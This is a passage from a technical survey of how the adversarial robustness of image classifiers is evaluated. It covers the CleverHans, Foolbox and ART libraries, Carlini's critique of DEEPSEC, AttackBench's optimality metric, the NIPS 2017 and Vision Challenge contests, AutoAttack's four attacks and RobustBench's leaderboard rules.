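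The rule depends on maintainers noticing and reporting which fixes affect scores. CleverHans' *Releases* page lists "various bug fixes" in version 3.1.0, a MINOR release, without giving their effects on scores. Foolbox, another widely used attack library, fixed a bug in one of its attacks in version 3.0.2, a PATCH release, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*. If that bug affected the attack's success, the CleverHans rule would have required version 4.

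### Does a high score mean a robust model?

The CleverHans report promises researchers who use the library that "a high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model", which is a much stronger claim than that their results are comparable. The argument above does not support this claim, because two models tested with the same program can both get scores that are far too high.

A weak test can satisfy the CleverHans report's rules for reporting results. Its sample sentence says that a model reached 97.9% accuracy on a test set altered by FGSM with a budget of 0.3. The sentence gives the library version, the attack and the budget, as the rules require, but FGSM is a weak attack, and a network that resists it may still have no resistance to PGD. CleverHans 2.1.0 includes PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which the report describes as quite powerful, but the rules don't require authors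 to run either. The library's attacks are also offered for training, so a developer could both train and test on its FGSM and still follow every instruction.

There is also a mistake in the report's description of FGSM. It prints the attack as

$$x^{*}\leftarrow x+\varepsilon\cdot\nabla_{x}J,$$

where *J* is the loss. The sign function is missing. In the correct version, every pixel value moves by the full ε, whatever the size of its gradient. In the printed version, a value with a gradient of 0.001 moves by 0.0003 when ε is 0.3, less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. Someone who coded the attack from this formula would get a very feeble attack and a very flattering score. The slip does no harm to people who run a correct program, which is a fair argument for distributing programs and not just formulas.

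A low score under a library attack shows that the model is weak, provided that the altered images obey the rules, but if the score is high, we know only that this attack found few failures with these settings.

### DEEPSEC

The premise that separate implementations of the same attack differ in strength was publicly tested in 2019. Ling and six co-authors presented DEEPSEC at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They had reimplemented 16 attacks and 13 defences with a shared interface and run them on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) found serious faults in both the code and the experiments. Carlini co-wrote the CleverHans report, so he was not a neutral party, but he presented the critique as a poster at the same conference, and others could check most of his points.

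He compared four attacks with other code or with earlier results. The success rate is the share of pictures for which the attack produced a wrong answer. JSMA, the second attack in the table, changes only the few pixels that do most to make the model assign a chosen label.

| Attack | Success reported by DEEPSEC | Success elsewhere | Where the second figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | New code, run on DEEPSEC's own model |
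| JSMA | 76% | 95% | CleverHans |
| Basic iterative method | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

The FGSM row is the best evidence because the model is the same in both columns. A 30.4% success rate leaves an accuracy of about 70%, while 66% leaves about 34%. If two papers had reported these figures for two defences, a reader would have wrongly inferred a 36-point improvement. The last two rows are weaker evidence because the earlier work used other networks.

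An unfinished draft on Carlini's website describes how he first checked the FGSM result. He copied the parameters of DEEPSEC's trained network into TensorFlow, the framework CleverHans then required, and confirmed that the copy gave the same predictions with the same confidence on every picture. CleverHans's FGSM fooled the copy 61% of the time. He then gave the altered pictures to the original DEEPSEC network, which also misclassified 61% of them. This second result holds even if CleverHans or the copy contains errors.

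DEEPSEC gave no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, two success rates would have to differ by about 19 points to be significantly different at the usual 95% level. The new code's 66% is almost five standard deviations above the mean, so chance does not explain it. The spread itself is suspicious, because FGSM makes no random choices and repeated runs on the same network and pictures should agree exactly. Even picking 1,000 new pictures each time would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points.

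Carlini also found that DEEPSEC's version of PGD adversarial training differed from the method of Mądry and colleagues in three ways. It trained on clean pictures as well as attacked ones, used a small network although the method needs a large one, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. DEEPSEC then ranked a simpler form of adversarial training above PGD training, contrary to earlier results. Weak attack code makes a defence look stronger than it is, and weak defence code makes it look weaker, so a platform that rewrites both can get a ranking wrong in either direction.

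Even with correct code, the comparison would have been invalid, because DEEPSEC made adversarial examples for an undefended network and replayed them on each defended one instead of attacking the defences directly. The paper called this white-box testing, although the attack used no information about the defended model. In the draft, Carlini compares this to building a computer that stores its numbers in a new byte order and declaring it secure because existing malware will not run on it.

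Replaying also distorted the comparison between attacks. DEEPSEC replayed only the pictures that had fooled the undefended network. LLC takes a single step towards the model's least likely label, and ILLC takes many small steps towards it. Against PGD adversarial training, LLC appeared to succeed 39% of the time and ILLC 16.3%, so the cruder attack looked more than twice as effective. But LLC had fooled the undefended network on only 134 of 1,000 pictures, and ILLC on all 1,000. Out of all 1,000 pictures, LLC fooled the defended network on about 52 and ILLC on 163.

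DEEPSEC's scores were averages, which hide the worst case, and some averaged over different threat models. Carlini explains that a DEEPSEC robustness of 60% would mean that an attacker who picks a threat model at random (ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%), and then one of its attacks at random, fails 60% of the time. NAT had the best average score on CIFAR-10, although it had already proved less accurate under direct attack than the method of Mądry and colleagues for every distance measure. DEEPSEC also tested several defences against attacks that they were never claimed to resist.

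Some of DEEPSEC's perturbation budgets were too large to be meaningful. On CIFAR-10, it allowed ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 and 0.2, roughly three and six times the usual 8/255, and elsewhere it went up to 0.6. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture plain grey. DEEPSEC also reported an MNIST result that should have prevented publication. An attacker with a budget of 0.6 did worse than one with 0.2, which cannot happen in a sound worst-case test because every change allowed within 0.2 is also allowed within 0.6.

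DEEPSEC concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. According to Carlini, most of them have no robustness against the best attacks. He examined four attacks and one defence in DEEPSEC's code and found a significant flaw in each. Correct open-source versions of all five were already available in CleverHans for comparison.

DEEPSEC's developers do not seem to have answered the critique in public. In the README, they say only that they have restructured the code to make it more readable and adaptable. They ask for bug reports on the project page, DeepSec's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, but do not mention the critique there. The repository was last changed on 21 May 2019, the month the critique came out, and has 15 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms' listing, *DEEPSEC*.

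### AttackBench

DEEPSEC was one platform, and its programmers may just have been careless. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) offers broader evidence. It tests 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' own repositories, on five CIFAR-10 networks. It also tests 35 of these implementations on four ImageNet networks.

To compare attacks fairly, AttackBench allows each one 2,000 queries per image, tracked by a counter around the model. A forward pass, which computes the model's scores, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, each count as one query. A typical attack needs one of each per step, so it gets 1,000 steps. When an attack reaches the limit, AttackBench stops it and keeps the best adversarial example found so far. Many libraries instead return the last image, which may be worse.

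AttackBench scores an attack by how small a change it needs. Let ρ be the model's clean accuracy, and plot the accuracy left under attack *a* as the budget grows from 0 to ε₀. Write *A*(*a*) for the area under that curve. A stronger attack pushes accuracy down sooner and leaves a smaller area. Now take, for every picture, the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found, and treat the result as the work of one ideal attack, *a\**. The limit ε₀ is the budget at which *a\** brings accuracy to zero. The optimality of attack *a* on this model is

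$$\xi(a)=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A(a)}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A(a^{*})}.$$

An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ leaves accuracy at ρ throughout, so its area is ρε₀ and its optimality is 0. An attack that equals *a\** on every picture gets 1. (The published formula has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ, which would be the accuracy at the largest budget, but the text around it makes clear that clean accuracy is meant.)

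Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy, and the ideal attack lowers it linearly to 0% at a budget of 10/255. With budgets measured in units of 1/255, the full rectangle has area 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the area under the ideal curve is 4.5. Another attack lowers accuracy linearly to only 30% at the same budget, so the area under its curve is 6. Its optimality is (9 − 6)/(9 − 4.5), or about 67%. AttackBench averages this figure over all the models to rank the attacks.

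The ideal attack is only the best of those tested, so an attack could score 100% without finding the true worst case if all 102 programs missed a harmful change. No attack reached 100%, which Cinà and colleagues take as a reason to combine several. FGSM, the attack in the CleverHans sample sentence, had an ℓ∞ optimality of 62.9% on CIFAR-10, among the worst results. The best attacks had about 97.5%.

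APGD is the clearest example of an attack whose implementations differ. It is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and it is part of the AutoAttack suite.

| Setting | Implementation | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | Inventors' code | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | about 26% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Inventors' code | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | ART | 77.5% |
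| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib | 97.0% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Inventors' code | 39.1% |

The 26% comes from a default setting that interacts badly with AttackBench's query limit, not from a programming error in the usual sense. ART's version starts the search from five random points by default, and the other versions start from one. APGD works at a fixed budget, so AttackBench runs it repeatedly at different budgets to find the smallest one that succeeds. With five starts at each budget, ART's version uses up its 2,000 queries before it gets to the small budgets. In an ordinary test at a single budget with no limit on queries, extra starts would do no harm and might help. The 65-point gap is therefore partly a product of AttackBench's rules, and it does not mean that every robustness score from ART's APGD is that far off. It does show that an attack's strength depends on its settings as well as on the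 algorithm and library, as the CleverHans report had argued.

In the ImageNet rows, the inventors' own code did surprisingly badly, while AdvLib's rewrite did well. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two use different loss functions by default, but did not test whether this explains the gap. A benchmark designer therefore cannot assume the original code is the right reference.

Some of the faults were ordinary bugs. One library's version of the DeepFool attack crashed when a picture had a particular label, and the inventors' version of another attack crashed unless all its starting points fooled the model. Crashes are relatively harmless because they are hard to overlook. An attack that finishes without an error but finds too little is much worse. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to audit attack code before relying on it, because many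 libraries rewrite attacks without checking them against the originals.

### The state of the libraries

CleverHans, Foolbox and ART all still exist, but some are better maintained than others. The details below come from pages that track open-source software: Snyk's *cleverhans*, Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans*, Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native*, Safety, NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* and Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*.

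| Library | Latest release | Signs of maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 4.0.0, July 2021 | No change to the code for almost two years; 45 open issues |
| Foolbox | 3.3.4, already the latest in September 2024 | Tests against PyTorch 1.10.1, a framework version from 2021 |
| ART | 1.20.1, after 1.20.0 in 2025 | Code changed in December 2025; 13 open issues |

ART is the most active of the three and is backed by the LF AI Foundation, whose *Trusted AI* page lists it among the foundation's projects. But an active library does not necessarily have strong attacks. In AttackBench, the top implementations came mostly from AdvLib, Foolbox and the attack inventors' own repositories, and seldom from ART or CleverHans. Despite its old test versions, Foolbox did better than ART.

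Each library has had to adapt to changes in the frameworks it runs on. CleverHans 4.0.0 dropped support for the first version of TensorFlow, which most of its early users had needed, and kept the old attacks in a separate folder. ART 1.20.0 dropped support for the same version and for MXNet, and removed the attacks that worked only with them. Foolbox's developers instead rewrote their library in 2020 so that the same attack code runs in three frameworks (Rauber, 2020, *Foolbox Native*). The inventor of an attack therefore need not program it three times, which removes one opportunity for versions of the attack to diverge.

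### Objections to a common library

A bug in a shared implementation affects everyone who uses it, and this has happened at least on a small scale. A Foolbox changelog on PyUp records a "serious bug" in one shared attack, and anyone who had used that attack may have published a score that was too high. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a security flaw in ART that became public in 2026. One component loaded model files without a standard safeguard, so a malicious file could run code on the tester's computer. Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists every version up to 1.20.1 as affected. This kind of flaw is a particular risk for a benchmark that tests models submitted by strangers.

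Private code is no safer, however. Sabre, a defence published in 2024, appeared to cut the success of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces this result to a bug in the evaluation code, and correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. A revised version of Sabre added a new component that also had a bug, and changing one more line brought its robust accuracy below the baseline's. A bug in a shared library affects more papers, but more people are in a position to find it, whereas the only reason to look for Sabre's bug was to refute Sabre. Readers can also use the library's version number to identify which papers may be affected.

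A second worry is that researchers will adapt their defences to the shared code, deliberately or not, by keeping whatever raises the score. A better-written library doesn't solve this, since researchers can adapt to any fixed set of programs. The practical answer is to treat library attacks as a minimum. Every defence is then tested to at least a known standard, and testers can add attacks designed for a particular defence without making the worst-case result less valid.

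It is harder to keep reference implementations from becoming outdated. The CleverHans report recommends using the same version of the library as the work being compared against, but a version from 2018 needs a framework that the current library no longer supports. After several years, retesting the old model with new code may be easier than running the old code.

### Checking the code

A benchmark can manage most of these problems by testing its attacks as carefully as its models. Three kinds of check detect different faults, and none requires much computing.

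One is to run the attack on models whose robustness is already known. A linear classifier with two labels is the simplest case. If the correct label leads by *m* and the weights are *w*, the prediction can withstand every ℓ∞ change exactly when

$$m>\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

A simple test could use three inputs with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, a lead of 0.08 and a budget of 0.1, with no input near the end of its range. The worst change lowers the lead by 0.1, so a correct FGSM program must flip the answer. A program that followed the formula printed in the CleverHans report, which omits the sign function, would lower the lead by only about 0.018 under the usual logistic loss. It would not flip the answer, so the programmer would notice the error at once.

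Networks with proofs of robustness allow a similar test on a realistic scale. Melis and colleagues trained a network for certification whose robust accuracy is at most 36.69%, so an attack that leaves its accuracy at 50% misses failures on at least 13% of the pictures. A result below the certified accuracy would point to a bug. An undefended network should lose almost all its accuracy at the usual budgets. With an unlimited budget, every attack should reach 100% success, because it could replace the whole picture. Cinà and colleagues recorded success at unlimited budget for this reason, and found that Foolbox's version of one attack reached only about 38% to 43% on CIFAR-10, depending on the norm. These tests set a minimum standard, because an attack can pass them all and still fail on a defence that happens to disrupt its search.

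Another precaution is to save the adversarial examples. With the altered pictures and the model, anyone can confirm a failure without running the attack, as Carlini did with DEEPSEC's network. The files for the whole CIFAR-10 test set take only about 123 megabytes at 32-bit precision, and they remain readable after the attack code has stopped working. The precision matters because, as Papernot and colleagues note, some successful changes are too small to survive rounding to whole brightness levels. DEEPSEC's folder of such pictures also shows the limits of the practice. Saved examples prove that the model they were made for fails, but replaying them on a different model gives little evidence of how robust that model is.

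The saved files also allow the results to be checked with a separate script, written by someone else and sharing no code with the attack. For each picture, the script should confirm that the original matches the official test set, that the change is within the budget, that every value lies between black and full brightness, and that the model's answer is wrong. The budget check would expose a PGD program that lets its changes accumulate past the limit. Comparisons between runs are also worth automating. Accuracy should never rise when the budget grows. Checking this would have flagged DEEPSEC's MNIST result. A long search that starts from the result of a short one and keeps the best picture it finds should never do worse than the short one.

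The script detects attacks that break the rules, and the models of known robustness reveal attacks that are too weak. Carlini considers rewriting an attack from scratch extremely valuable, provided that the programmer then compares the result with existing code. His complaint about DEEPSEC was that it skipped this comparison.

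## A fixed suite of attacks for every model

Scores are not comparable if each developer chooses which attacks to run and with what settings, even when the attack code is correct. Researchers have tried three ways to remove that choice. In a contest, attackers and defenders submit programs by a deadline and the organisers run them against each other. In an open challenge, someone publishes a model or a claim and invites anyone to break it. With a fixed suite, the benchmark's maintainers run the same attacks on every model and rank the results on a leaderboard.

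### Contests with a deadline

Google Brain organised a contest in adversarial attacks and defences for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers cannot establish how well their own defence works by testing it with attacks they prepared themselves, because a new attack may work in a way they did not anticipate. Independent teams that want to win approximate real attackers better.

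By the deadline, teams had entered 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret ImageNet-style pictures, with ℓ∞ budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, and gave the altered pictures to every defence. Attackers knew nothing about the individual defences and could not query them. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks. Afterwards, the organisers also worked out how each defence had done against the attack that was most effective against it.

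| Final rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winner was the denoising network whose accuracy Uesato and colleagues later reduced to 0%. Ranking by the last column would have put the 24th entry first. Even 53.6% overstates worst-case accuracy, since it was measured against a single attack rather than the worst attack for each picture. The contest showed how well defences coped with attacks written by strangers, which happen in practice but are easier to withstand than the worst case.

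The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge gave attackers more access to the model. An attack could query it up to 1,000 times per picture, though it saw only the label returned (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, 2020). The scoring was also stricter. For each picture, the organisers took the smallest ℓ2 change with which any of the five best attacks had fooled the model, and the model's score was the median of these distances. The median is the budget at which the model fails on half the pictures. It ignores how easily the weaker half fails, so a model can still have the top score even if barely measurable changes fool it on 40% of the pictures.

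The defence track drew 352 participants and the two attack tracks 96 and 63. Testing every attack against every model would have required too much computation. With 100 attacks, 100 models, 200 pictures and 1,000 queries for each combination, the models would have had to answer two billion queries, which could take 925 days on one graphics processor. The organisers used knockout rounds instead, which cut the maximum to 82 days. After the contest they attacked the three winning defences with four gradient-based attacks and full access to the models. Only a small part of the improvement over the baselines remained in this white-box test.

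Both contests produced new attacks as well as defences. One of these attacks, which added momentum to the basic iterative method, won the attack tracks in 2017. But a defence invented after the deadline cannot get a score without another contest.

### Open challenges

Mądry and colleagues trained one robust digit classifier as the only target of their *MNIST challenge* (2017). They published its architecture, its training code and a cryptographic fingerprint of its parameter file, but kept the parameters secret. The fingerprint would let them prove later that they had not swapped the model. Anyone could email them the 10,000 test digits with each pixel altered by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. A script checked that the changes stayed within this limit and counted the classifier's errors. The best of these black-box attacks left the classifier with 92.76% accuracy. The group ran a *CIFAR10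 challenge* (2017) in the same format.

In October 2017 Mądry and colleagues released the secret parameters, and in November they started a second leaderboard for white-box attacks. PGD with 50 random restarts first reduced the accuracy to 89.62%. Twelve more attacks followed over almost four years, and the best, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%. The challenge closed in May 2022. Many people with full access had worked on the network for years and lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points further, which is unusually good evidence about that network but no evidence about any other. Croce and colleagues also suspect that some attacks have become overfitted to the few models that everyone uses for practice. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the best attack was only 0.03 points ahead of the second best.

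The website RobustML extends the open invitation to published defences in general. Each row lists a defence, its threat model, the developers' claim and any analysis by outsiders. One row records a 2016 claim that an attacker who may change up to 112 pixels of a handwritten digit succeeds only 0.45% of the time. The site requires no baseline attack, so a missing outside analysis could mean that the model is robust or that nobody has tried to attack it. Croce and colleagues found that outsiders sent in analyses too rarely for the site to give an up-to-date picture of the field.

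### The four attacks in AutoAttack

A fixed suite at least guarantees that every model on the list has been attacked. But nobody adjusts the attacks to each model, so they have to work on networks their inventors have never seen. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which was designed for this. It contains four attacks and has no settings for the user to choose.

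The first two attacks use APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout. If the step is too long, the search jumps over the best points, and if it is too short, the search gets stuck near its start. APGD begins with a step of 2ε, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. In a run of 100 rounds, it reviews its progress after rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step in either of two cases:

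- fewer than 75% of the moves since the last review raised the loss;
- the step stayed the same at the last review and the highest loss found has not improved since.

After halving the step, APGD continues from the best picture found so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly. With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of six hand-set versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models.

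That usual loss is the cross-entropy, which developers also use for training. Write *z*ⱼ for the model's score for label *j*, and *y* for the correct label. Then

$$\mathrm{CE}=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The gradient depends on the probabilities that the scores imply. If three labels score 5, 3 and 1 and the first is correct, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and the gradient is informative. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the label the model gives to any picture, so the model is exactly as robust. But the wrong labels' probabilities are now about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, too small for the usual 32-bit number format, and the computer rounds them to zero. The gradient then becomes zero, so the attack has no direction to move in.

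For the second attack, Croce and Hein replaced the cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits ratio. (Logits are the raw scores.) Let *w* be the highest score among the wrong labels, *a* the highest score of all and *b* the third highest. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{w-z_y}{a-b}.$$

In the example, the DLR loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives (300 − 500)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5. The factor of 100 cancels, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. Adding a constant to every score makes no difference either. The Carlini–Wagner loss is only the numerator, so it would go from −2 to −200. A positive DLR loss means the model has picked a wrong label.

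AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which pushes one chosen wrong label above the correct one. It runs this attack once for each of the nine wrong labels that score highest on the original picture, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10. Targeting each label separately takes more computing than pushing towards whichever wrong label scores highest at the time, but it lowered the measured accuracy on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, in one case by more than 12 points.

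FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, rather than maximizing the loss within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct label and a target label as flat, moves to the nearest point on it, and pulls the result back towards the original picture. The attack succeeds if the final change is within the budget. The original FAB needed the gradient of every label's score at every step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack again limits it to nine targets.

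The last one, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the picture, keeps the change if the model's scores move closer to an error, then tries again, using smaller squares over time. It stops after 5,000 queries. AutoAttack runs the four attacks in this order, each on the pictures the model still classifies correctly.

### The re-evaluation of 2020

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 recent papers. In 48 of the 49 tests on models without random components, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy below the figure in the original paper. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight of those. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to 0%. In the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original result, which had used 180 restarts of PGD.

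A few CIFAR-10 results illustrate why the suite needs attacks of different kinds. All are robust accuracies at a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Controlling Neural Level Sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
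| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The cross-entropy attack hardly ever fooled the level-sets model, because the model's scores were so large that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Croce and Hein got a far more accurate result from the same loss by dividing the scores by a constant. FAB never fooled the k-winners-take-all model, leaving its accuracy at the clean value of 79.28%. Square Attack did best on that model, although it is the weakest of the four on ordinary adversarial training. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable. It was never more than 12 points worse than the best single attack on any model, whereas the cross-entropy attack was once 89 points worse.

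The ranking changed too. Bilateral training had appeared to beat plain adversarial training by more than 11 points, but turned out to be almost 15 points behind it. Better attacks do not fully explain every drop, since some papers had tested only a subset of the pictures, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models themselves. But these factors cannot explain differences of 30 points. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not present it as the strongest attack possible.

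### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench turned the suite into a permanent leaderboard. It covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet at the usual budgets, which are the same for both CIFAR sets. Croce and colleagues exclude three types of model:

- Models whose gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere. A defence that first rounds each brightness value to one of a few levels is an example, because a tiny change usually disappears in the rounding.
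- Models with random components. They can get the same picture right on one run and wrong on the next, so robust accuracy would need a different definition, and their gradients are noisy.
- Models that run an optimisation loop while classifying, for example to clean the picture step by step. Computing a gradient through the whole loop is very difficult or very expensive.

Their reason is that these features often make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. Developers must also supply a public paper and the trained model, which can stay private. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves and mark a score as unverified if they have not received the model.

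The rules make the scores comparable, but they exclude defences that may be good. Croce and Hein's own experience supports excluding models with random components. To test such models, they had to modify the suite by averaging 20 gradients for each step and removing FAB, and they then found drops of more than 10 points in seven of nine cases. Later work suggests that the standard version is still unsuitable for these models. *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that AutoAttack uses a single run to determine whether it has fooled the model. A picture that the model got wrong by chance therefore drops out of the search, although the model may get it right next time.

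However, according to RobustBench's documentation, some defences that its rules exclude have provable guarantees. The best known is randomised smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. A defence's absence from the leaderboard therefore doesn't mean it is weak, and the top model is only the best of those that AutoAttack can test. This limit seems reasonable for a ranking, because an open list with unreliable scores would favour whichever defence was hardest to attack, as the 2020 results had shown. Someone choosing a defence for actual use also has to consider those that aren't on the leaderboard.

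### The warning flag and the second column

A model can satisfy all three rules and still give misleading results, as k-winners-take-all did. Square Attack uses only the model's scores, so it should rarely succeed where attacks with full access to the model have failed. If it does, something is probably wrong with the gradients. Croce and colleagues therefore added a warning that appears when Square Attack lowers the accuracy left by the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points, or 20 pictures out of 10,000. When they restarted Square Attack 30 times on k-winners-take-all, the model's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

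The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any other valid attack has produced. It ranks models by best-known robust accuracy.

This column also answers the most serious objection to a fixed suite, which is that developers can fit their defences to it. The same objection applies to shared attack libraries. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether a defence is more robust or just hard for these four attacks to break. In April 2026, the leaderboard contained four cases in which developers added a component to an existing robust model and the score under AutoAttack went up.

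| Addition and original model | Data | Original model, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

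In all four cases, RobustBench records another attack that left the extended model slightly less robust than the original. For the neural ODE block, the attack only had to reuse pictures that fooled the original model. MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's internal signals, and the successful attack used APGD with a smooth substitute for that step when computing the gradient. The 75.28% in the second row is the highest robust accuracy in Bunzel's survey, but the corrected figure of 73.10% puts the model second, behind the one it was built on.

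So the reply to the objection works when somebody makes the effort. The flag is less helpful, because it marks the neural ODE model but none of the three MeanSparse models, and about a third of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries, mostly old ones, have "unknown" in that column. Another attack has beaten AutoAttack on 16 of the 99, but by less than 0.4 points in 12 of those cases, which is a good sign for the suite. When the two columns agree, though, a reader cannot tell whether outside attacks failed or nobody tried any. RobustML had a more severe form of this problem. On RobustBench it may be getting worse, since the latest date on the CIFAR-10 board in April 2026 was August 2024, and by February 2026 the code had not changed for 11 months.

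### Proposals to change the suite

Croce and colleagues promised to replace AutoAttack if another attack without adjustable settings consistently did better on many models with a similar amount of computation. They have not done so, and in September 2026 *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool. Some outside attacks beat it, but often by very little. According to RobustBench, an attack called MALT lowered the leading CIFAR-100 model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image.

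*Less Is More* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) suggests shortening the suite, based on tests of different combinations of its attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. On a typical adversarially trained network, the two APGD attacks had a success rate of 32.2% after about nine minutes. Adding FAB and Square Attack increased the total time to 41 minutes but left the success rate unchanged. Results were nearly the same on two other robust networks. On a fourth network, whose defence works by obscuring its gradients, FAB again added nothing, but Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. FAB therefore looks dispensable for current models. Dropping Square Attack would be a mistake, because RobustBench's warning depends on it. Running it on a random sample of the pictures would probably preserve most of the warning's value and take much less time.

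*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many properties of image classifiers, used the older FGSM and PGD attacks because AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, too low to tell them apart. The complaint is fair, but switching to weaker attacks is a doubtful remedy. Those models have almost no robust accuracy at that budget, and part of any spread under a weaker attack only reflects how hard each model is to attack. Running the full suite at a smaller budget would separate them without that problem. The paper also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

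*Auto-ART* (2026) describes software that automates more of the testing, with modules that correspond to gaps its developers identified in nine earlier sources. They call reliable evaluation contested and still evolving. One of their examples is TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, which can produce misleading gradients under certain training settings even though it follows all of RobustBench's rules. Another is RDI, which measures how well the network's internal features separate the classes instead of running an attack. It is about 30 times faster than PGD, but because it produces no altered pictures, nobody can check a failure by hand, and the result is not an upper bound on robust accuracy.

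*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) departs furthest from a fixed suite. A language model must write an attack for each published defence in a set and produce 1,000 altered pictures within the budget. The benchmark then plots each defence's remaining accuracy. It is designed to grade the language model, but the same set-up could serve a leaderboard of defences. A language model that did well could design an attack for every new entry, so the maintainers would no longer have to wait for volunteers. They would have to fix the language model's version and its time limit for each defence as carefully as they now fix the four attacks.

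## Adaptive attacks and hidden weaknesses

An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, and some models score well against all four without being robust, usually because of gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model's gradients are masked when they do not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient will not find them.

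### A zero gradient and an easy target

Suppose a classifier takes a single brightness value, rounds it to the nearest multiple of 10, subtracts 125, and outputs "light" if the result is positive and "dark" if negative. A value of 123 rounds to 120, so the output is "dark". Changing 123 very slightly leaves the rounded value at 120, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. But raising the value by 3, well within a budget of 8, gives 126, which rounds to 130 and changes the output to "light".

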